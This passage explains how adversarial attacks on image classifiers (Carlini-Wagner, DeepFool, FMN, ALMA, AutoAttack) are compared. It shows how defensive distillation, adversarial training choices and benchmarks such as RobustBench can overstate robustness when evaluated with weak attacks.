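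Multiplying the two-pixel classifier's score by 100 has the same effect. The score becomes f = 300x₁ + 400x₂ − 250, which is 100 at the starting image. Its gradient has length 500, so the boundary is still 100/500 = 0.2 away and the classifier is as easy to fool as before. But in 32-bit arithmetic, class A's probability is now exactly 1 and its gradient is 0, so BIM leaves the image unchanged and a version of DeepFool that works with probabilities divides by zero.

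Carlini and Wagner attribute DeepFool's failure on distilled networks to this effect. A version of DeepFool that uses logits should have avoided it, because scaling the logits doesn't change its step.

Carlini and Wagner's attack uses logits and searches for the weight c, so it adapts to the larger scale. The threshold for c falls from 0.08 to 0.0008 on the enlarged classifier, and the search succeeds with its first value, 0.001. The attack succeeded on every image against the distilled networks. The older penalty method, which had failed with cross-entropy, also worked with their logit loss, so its optimiser had not caused the failure.

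An attack that uses logits can still fail. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes a few pixels at a time, failed on distilled networks even in its logit version because it treats changes in all logits as equally important. If changing a pixel raises the target's logit by 10 and the logit of a very unlikely class by 15, JSMA does not change the pixel, although doing so would help. This mistake does more harm when the logits are larger.

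The table gives the mean distances that Carlini and Wagner's attacks found on their CIFAR-10 networks, all with a success rate of 100%.

| Target class | L2, ordinary | L2, distilled | L-infinity, ordinary | L-infinity, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.0092 | 0.002 |
| Random | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| Hardest | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

The 0.002 is probably a misprint for 0.02, since it is only half of one brightness level. Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation adds almost no robustness and that their L2 attack does only slightly worse against it. This fits their MNIST results well, where the easiest-target distance rose from 1.36 to 1.7, but on CIFAR-10 the distances roughly doubled. Distillation may have given the CIFAR-10 network some protection, but a distance of 0.36 is still below the usual L2 limit of 0.5, and the protection is far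 weaker than one would expect from a success rate of 0.5%.

The temperature experiments show the error most clearly. In the original MNIST tests, the attack's success rate fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, which suggested that robustness grew with temperature. Carlini and Wagner saw the same decline when they repeated the test with JSMA. With their L2 attack, they found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the mean distance to an adversarial example. Raising the temperature had made older attacks fail more often without moving the decision boundary further from the inputs.

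### An MNIST network that reverses the ranking

Carlini-Wagner can fail where other attacks succeed. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran seven attacks on an MNIST network trained with interval bounds. This training computes, layer by layer, the range of values each unit could take if each pixel changed by no more than a set budget, and penalises the network if those ranges allow a wrong label. One of the seven, the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), grows and shrinks its budget as DDN does, but also works with other distance measures.

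| Attack | Success rate | Median L2 distance | Gradients per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.63% | – | 90,000 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |

In earlier tests by the same researchers on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, Carlini-Wagner's perturbations were less than half as long as DeepFool's. Here DeepFool fools about twenty times as many images as Carlini-Wagner, with about one two-thousandth of the gradients. Results from Carlini-Wagner alone would suggest that over 95% of the images resist attack at any distance, which is impossible because an attacker with no distance limit can always succeed.

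DeepFool's result is also wrong, but the error is harder to notice because its success rate is high, at 93.4%. Its median L2 distance is 5.31, more than four times ALMA's 1.26. These distances are equivalent to changing all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.19 and 0.045, respectively. FAB has the same problem, with a median 2.7 times ALMA's, although it nearly matched the best attacks on the undefended CIFAR-10 network.

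The number of steps matters too. With 100 steps instead of 1,000, FMN's success rate fell to 67.8%, and ALMA's median distance quadrupled, making it about as poor as DeepFool's. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 100 steps had been enough for ALMA to do well. Settings that work on one network may therefore fail on another.

The ranking also changes on undefended networks trained on larger images. On CIFAR-10, the median distances for Carlini-Wagner, ALMA, FMN and FAB were within 0.02 of each other. On an undefended ImageNet network, Carlini-Wagner's median distance was 0.21, about twice the 0.10 that the other three reached.

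### Taking the smaller distance for each image

Since no attack is always the strongest, an evaluator can run several and keep the smallest distance for each image. Suppose Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool attack five images that the network classifies correctly, and find these L2 distances:

| Image | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Smaller distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
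| 3 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Robust accuracy at 0.15 | 60% | 40% | 20% |

At a budget of 0.15, Carlini-Wagner leaves images 2, 4 and 5 correctly classified, so robust accuracy is 60%. DeepFool leaves images 3 and 4, which gives 40%. Only image 4 is correctly classified under both attacks, so combined robust accuracy is 20%. Reporting only the stronger attack, DeepFool, would double the apparent robustness to 40%, and averaging the two results would raise it to 50%.

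Combining attacks in this way is fair to the network because each of the smaller distances belongs to a real adversarial example, so it can only bring the estimate closer to the truth. The benefit depends on the budget. At 0.125, both attacks succeed only on image 1, and all three columns give 80%. At 0.19, measured robustness is 40% under each attack alone and 0% under the two combined.

Combining the attacks by taking the smaller distance for each image halves robust accuracy at a distance of 0.15, but the median distance remains 0.14, the same as for DeepFool alone.

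### Training on an attack's examples

In adversarial training, a network learns from perturbed images with their correct labels, and the choice of attack affects both the network and the measurement of its robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested this by training their networks for five more epochs (passes through the training set) on perturbed images only, using DeepFool's perturbations in some runs and FGSM's in others.

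DeepFool's examples increased the average distance to the boundary by about 40% on NIN, the more accurate of their two CIFAR-10 networks. FGSM's examples sometimes reduced it. The test errors on unmodified images changed as follows:

| Network | Five more epochs on unmodified images | On DeepFool examples | On FGSM examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

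Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large. To check, they doubled and tripled DeepFool's perturbations before training on them, and the resulting networks were less robust. A large enough perturbation can turn a handwritten 1 into an actual 7, so training the network to label it a 1 gives it a wrong example.

They then showed that the attack used for evaluation can change whether training appears to improve robustness. They trained NIN on FGSM examples again, at a lower learning rate, and measured its robustness after each epoch with both DeepFool and FGSM. The DeepFool measurements showed a loss of robustness after the first epoch. The FGSM measurements did not show this loss and overstated the later improvement, so someone who used FGSM for both training and testing would have concluded that the training worked from the start.

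The same objection applies to the 40% gain from DeepFool's examples, because DeepFool was also used to measure it. In AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, the distances DeepFool found were further from the best known ones on adversarially trained networks than on an undefended one. Part of the 40% may therefore come from DeepFool getting worse at finding the boundary, and a second attack would have helped to separate this from a real gain in robustness.

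Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 on SuperDeepFool's examples and used several attacks to compare it with the network that Rony and colleagues had trained on DDN's examples. The table gives median L2 distances.

| Evaluating attack | Trained on SuperDeepFool | Trained on DDN |
|---|---|---|
| SuperDeepFool | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| DDN | 1.02 | 0.73 |
| FAB | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| ALMA | 1.06 | 0.71 |
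| FMN | 1.43 | 1.43 |

FMN shows no difference in median perturbation size between the networks, but the other four attacks put the first network's median 37 to 49% higher. Those four also find much shorter perturbations than FMN on both networks, so FMN's tie is a failure of the attack and the other four results are more reliable. The first network's advantage does not depend on using SuperDeepFool to test its own network, since DDN, FAB and ALMA also give that network a higher median.

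The size of the advantage still depends on the measure. Under AutoAttack at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the network trained on SuperDeepFool's examples was only 0.6% better. Both medians are well above 0.5, so the two robustness curves can be close at that budget and separate at larger ones.

### Halting early during training

Friendly adversarial training applies DeepFool's stopping rule to PGD to train better networks. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* because full-strength PGD can push training images deep into other classes' regions. The network then has to give neighbouring images different labels, which lowers its accuracy on unmodified images.

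Ordinary adversarial training uses the image with the highest loss within the budget. Friendly training looks for an image x′ that is already misclassified, but only just:

minimise J(x′, y) over x′ within the budget, subject to J(x′, y) − min J(x′, k) ≥ ρ, with the minimum over all classes k.

With cross-entropy, the left side of that condition is the highest logit minus the true class's logit. The margin ρ therefore works like Carlini-Wagner's confidence parameter κ, requiring a wrong class's logit to exceed the true class's by at least ρ. If the attack can't cause a misclassification within the budget, training uses the highest-loss image as usual.

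Zhang and colleagues run PGD and stop it τ steps after the label changes. On the two-pixel classifier, BIM changed the label at step 3. With τ = 0, training would use the image from that step, (0.35, 0.35), where f is −0.05, and with τ = 1 it would use the image from step 4, (0.30, 0.30), where f is −0.40.

On CIFAR-10, networks trained with attacks that stopped at the first misclassification (τ = 0) had the highest accuracy on unmodified images but lower robust accuracy. Running the attack for one more step (τ = 1) raised robust accuracy and slightly lowered accuracy on unmodified images. Beyond τ = 2, robust accuracy levelled off while accuracy on unmodified images kept falling, so Zhang and colleagues recommend trying values of τ from 0 to 3.

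Zhang and colleagues found that examples exactly at the first misclassification are not the best ones for training. This is compatible with the harm caused by doubling and tripling DeepFool perturbations. In the experiments that compared training budgets, each PGD step was a tenth of the budget, so one extra step moves an image only slightly further into the wrong class. Both studies suggest that training benefits from examples near the decision boundary.

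Stopping early also saves computation, especially at the start of training, when a few steps are enough to fool the network. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps, so the examples get harder without a preset schedule. Ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 failed when the perturbation budget exceeded about 0.06, while friendly training still produced robust networks.

Whether friendly training improves robustness depends partly on who is attacking. Zhang and colleagues combined it with TRADES, a training method that balances ordinary accuracy against stable predictions under attack. They trained the friendly version with a budget of 16/255, then compared its accuracy with that of ordinary TRADES on a WRN-34-10:

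| Test attack | TRADES | Friendly TRADES | Difference, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.92% | 84.39% | −0.53 |
| FGSM | 61.06% | 61.73% | +0.67 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 56.61% | 57.12% | +0.51 |
| PGD, 100 steps | 55.47% | 56.07% | +0.60 |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss | 54.47% | 54.36% | −0.11 |

The last attack uses Carlini and Wagner's logit loss with a fixed perturbation budget, and does not search for the smallest perturbation. It is the strongest attack in the table and the only one under which ordinary TRADES scores higher. The gap of 0.11 points is smaller than the variation between training runs, so that row is best read as a tie. The PGD rows alone would have suggested a small but consistent win over ordinary TRADES.

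### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced together with Auto-PGD, turns the practice of combining attacks into a standard test. It runs four attacks at one budget:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss;
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio;
- FAB, the successor to DeepFool;
- Square, a random search that uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it, or equivalently, if the smallest of the four distances exceeds the budget. Each attack runs only on the images that all the earlier attacks failed on, so robust networks take more computation to test. Scionis and colleagues counted an average of 195 forward and backward passes per image on a network with no robust accuracy, and 7,566 on one with 77.1% robust accuracy.

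AutoAttack addresses several of the failures described above. Its APGD attack with the DLR loss can handle the large logits that make cross-entropy attacks fail, and Square can still work when the gradients are useless.

AutoAttack became the standard test for RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust networks. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues compare attacks on 50 CIFAR-10 test images, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. Their example network classifies 46 of the images correctly. Foolbox's PGD leaves a robust accuracy of 58%, or 29 images. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy fools 19 of the 46 and leaves 27, or 54%. Auto-PGD with the logits ratio fools one more, leaving 52%. Fifty images are too few to measure the network's robustness, since each is worth two percentage points, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack on the full test set is 59.53%. But all the attacks were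 run on the same images, so the fall from 58% to 52% comes from the attacks alone.

Published robust accuracy can fall by a similar amount when the attack changes. RobustBench lists one WideResNet-34-20 with the 58% robust accuracy that the model's developers reported and 53.42% under AutoAttack.

The leaderboard also lists the friendly version of TRADES, at 53.51%, compared with 53.08% for ordinary TRADES. Its accuracy on unmodified images is 84.52%, so it is probably one of the networks trained at 16/255. The friendly version therefore scores higher under both AutoAttack and PGD, though both AutoAttack figures are about 3.5 points lower than those under 20-step PGD.

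RobustBench restricts the defences it accepts because a fixed set of attacks can't handle every design. A network must generally have nonzero gradients with respect to its input, always give the same output for the same image, and not run an optimisation loop while classifying. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much real robustness. Developers might also tune a defence specifically to resist AutoAttack. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs for one specific defence, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for each network.

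The newest CIFAR-10 entries in the project's published model tables date from 2024. These are the leaders, with an undefended network for comparison:

| Network | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) | L-infinity, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| WideResNet-70-16, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
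| Undefended WideResNet-28-10 | Either | 94.78% | 0.00% |

The leaders are clearly more robust than the undefended network, and no plausible change of attack would reverse that. The order of neighbouring entries on the leaderboard is less certain. The runners-up, at 73.10% and 84.33%, are both within 0.7 points of first place, and replacing one attack in the bundle can change a result by more than that.

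Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues replaced the targeted Auto-PGD attack in AutoAttack with SuperDeepFool and tested six robust CIFAR-10 networks at an L2 budget of 0.5. The modified AutoAttack used fewer gradients on every network, and less than half as many on three. Robust accuracy fell on four networks, rose on one and stayed the same on the sixth. The rise was 0.8 points, and the largest fall was 4.2 points, from 67.6% to 63.4%. They describe the original and modified AutoAttack as similar in strength, which fits three or four of the networks but not the two that lost about four points.

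### Choosing the attacks and the budget

AutoAttack measures one point on the robustness curve, at a perturbation size the evaluator chooses. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues proposed measuring the whole curve with a set of minimum-norm attacks. They collected 30 robust networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They used 17 to choose the attacks and the other 13 to test whether that choice worked on networks that hadn't informed it.

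A greedy algorithm builds the bundle from a larger pool of attacks. The bundle's attack optimality index measures how close it comes to the best curve from the whole pool. In each round, the algorithm calculates how much giving each attack more passes through the network would raise this index per extra pass, then chooses the option with the largest gain. For example, it would choose 200 more passes that raise the average index by 0.02 over 1,000 passes that raise it by 0.05. It stops when it has used its total allowance of passes or when no option improves the index.

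For L2 and an allowance of 4,000 passes per image, the algorithm chose this bundle:

| Attack | Passes |
|---|---|
| ALMA | 1,000 |
| Primal-dual gradient descent, including restarts | 1,400 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD with the logits ratio, including restarts | 1,100 |
| Minimum-norm Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | 500 |

Primal-dual gradient descent updates the penalty for correct classification along with the image, so like ALMA it avoids Carlini-Wagner's separate search for c.

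This bundle matched or beat AutoAttack's index on 12 of the 13 held-out networks. The larger bundle, with 12,000 passes, also did so on 12 networks in L2, where its average index was 99.6%, compared with 97.1% for AutoAttack. In L-infinity, it matched or beat AutoAttack on 10.

The comparison of indices favours the new bundle in two ways. First, AutoAttack doesn't return distances, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below these lines, AutoAttack looks weaker than it is. Second, the reference curve comes from the same pool of attacks as the bundle, and that pool excludes FAB and Square, which are part of AutoAttack.

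Robust accuracy at the standard budget avoids both problems. At an L2 budget of 0.5, the 12,000-pass bundle lowered accuracy more than AutoAttack on seven of the eight held-out CIFAR-10 networks and matched it on the eighth. The average difference was 0.7 points, and the largest was 1.5 (62.7% with the bundle, 64.2% with AutoAttack), so the bundle's advantage in L2 is modest on CIFAR-10. In L-infinity, AutoAttack was slightly stronger at the standard budgets, by an average of 0.2 points across all 13 networks.

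The choice of budget had a larger effect on the rankings. When Scionis and colleagues ranked the 20 CIFAR-10 defences with AutoAttack at ten L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Some of these moves probably matter little, because at very small budgets the order mostly reflects accuracy on unmodified images, and at very large ones nearly every network's accuracy is close to zero.

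Scionis and colleagues rank defences without choosing a perturbation size by comparing the areas under their robustness curves. Each defence's score is its area divided by that of a hypothetical network that, on each image, is as robust as the most robust network in the collection. One network trained for L-infinity ranked first in L-infinity with 87.7%, but only 16th of 20 in L2 with 54.2%. AutoAttack at 8/255 had placed it third in L-infinity. The area gives a single ranking for each distance, but it can hide a weakness at the perturbation sizes a user cares about.

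An evaluator who measures the whole curve can also stop early, because running more attacks can only lower a network's curve. If a new defence's curve after 4,000 passes lies below an older defence's curve after 12,000, further testing can't raise it above the older one. Scionis and colleagues rejected one network this way with a third of the usual computation. This shows only which defence would score higher in their test, since a stronger attack might still lower the older defence's curve.

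The pool contains several successors of BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, but not the original attacks. The minimum-norm Auto-PGD derives from BIM, and ALMA derives from the penalty approach that Carlini and Wagner refined. DeepFool's closest successors, FAB and SuperDeepFool, are absent, but the minimum-norm Auto-PGD uses DeepFool's central formula to set its first budget, dividing a loss value by the length of the loss gradient.

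Every attack in the pool needs useful gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't faithfully evaluate defences that hide gradients, and suggest adding attacks that work without them. Without such attacks, a defence that breaks the gradients of the logits, and not just those of the softmax, could score highly without being robust.
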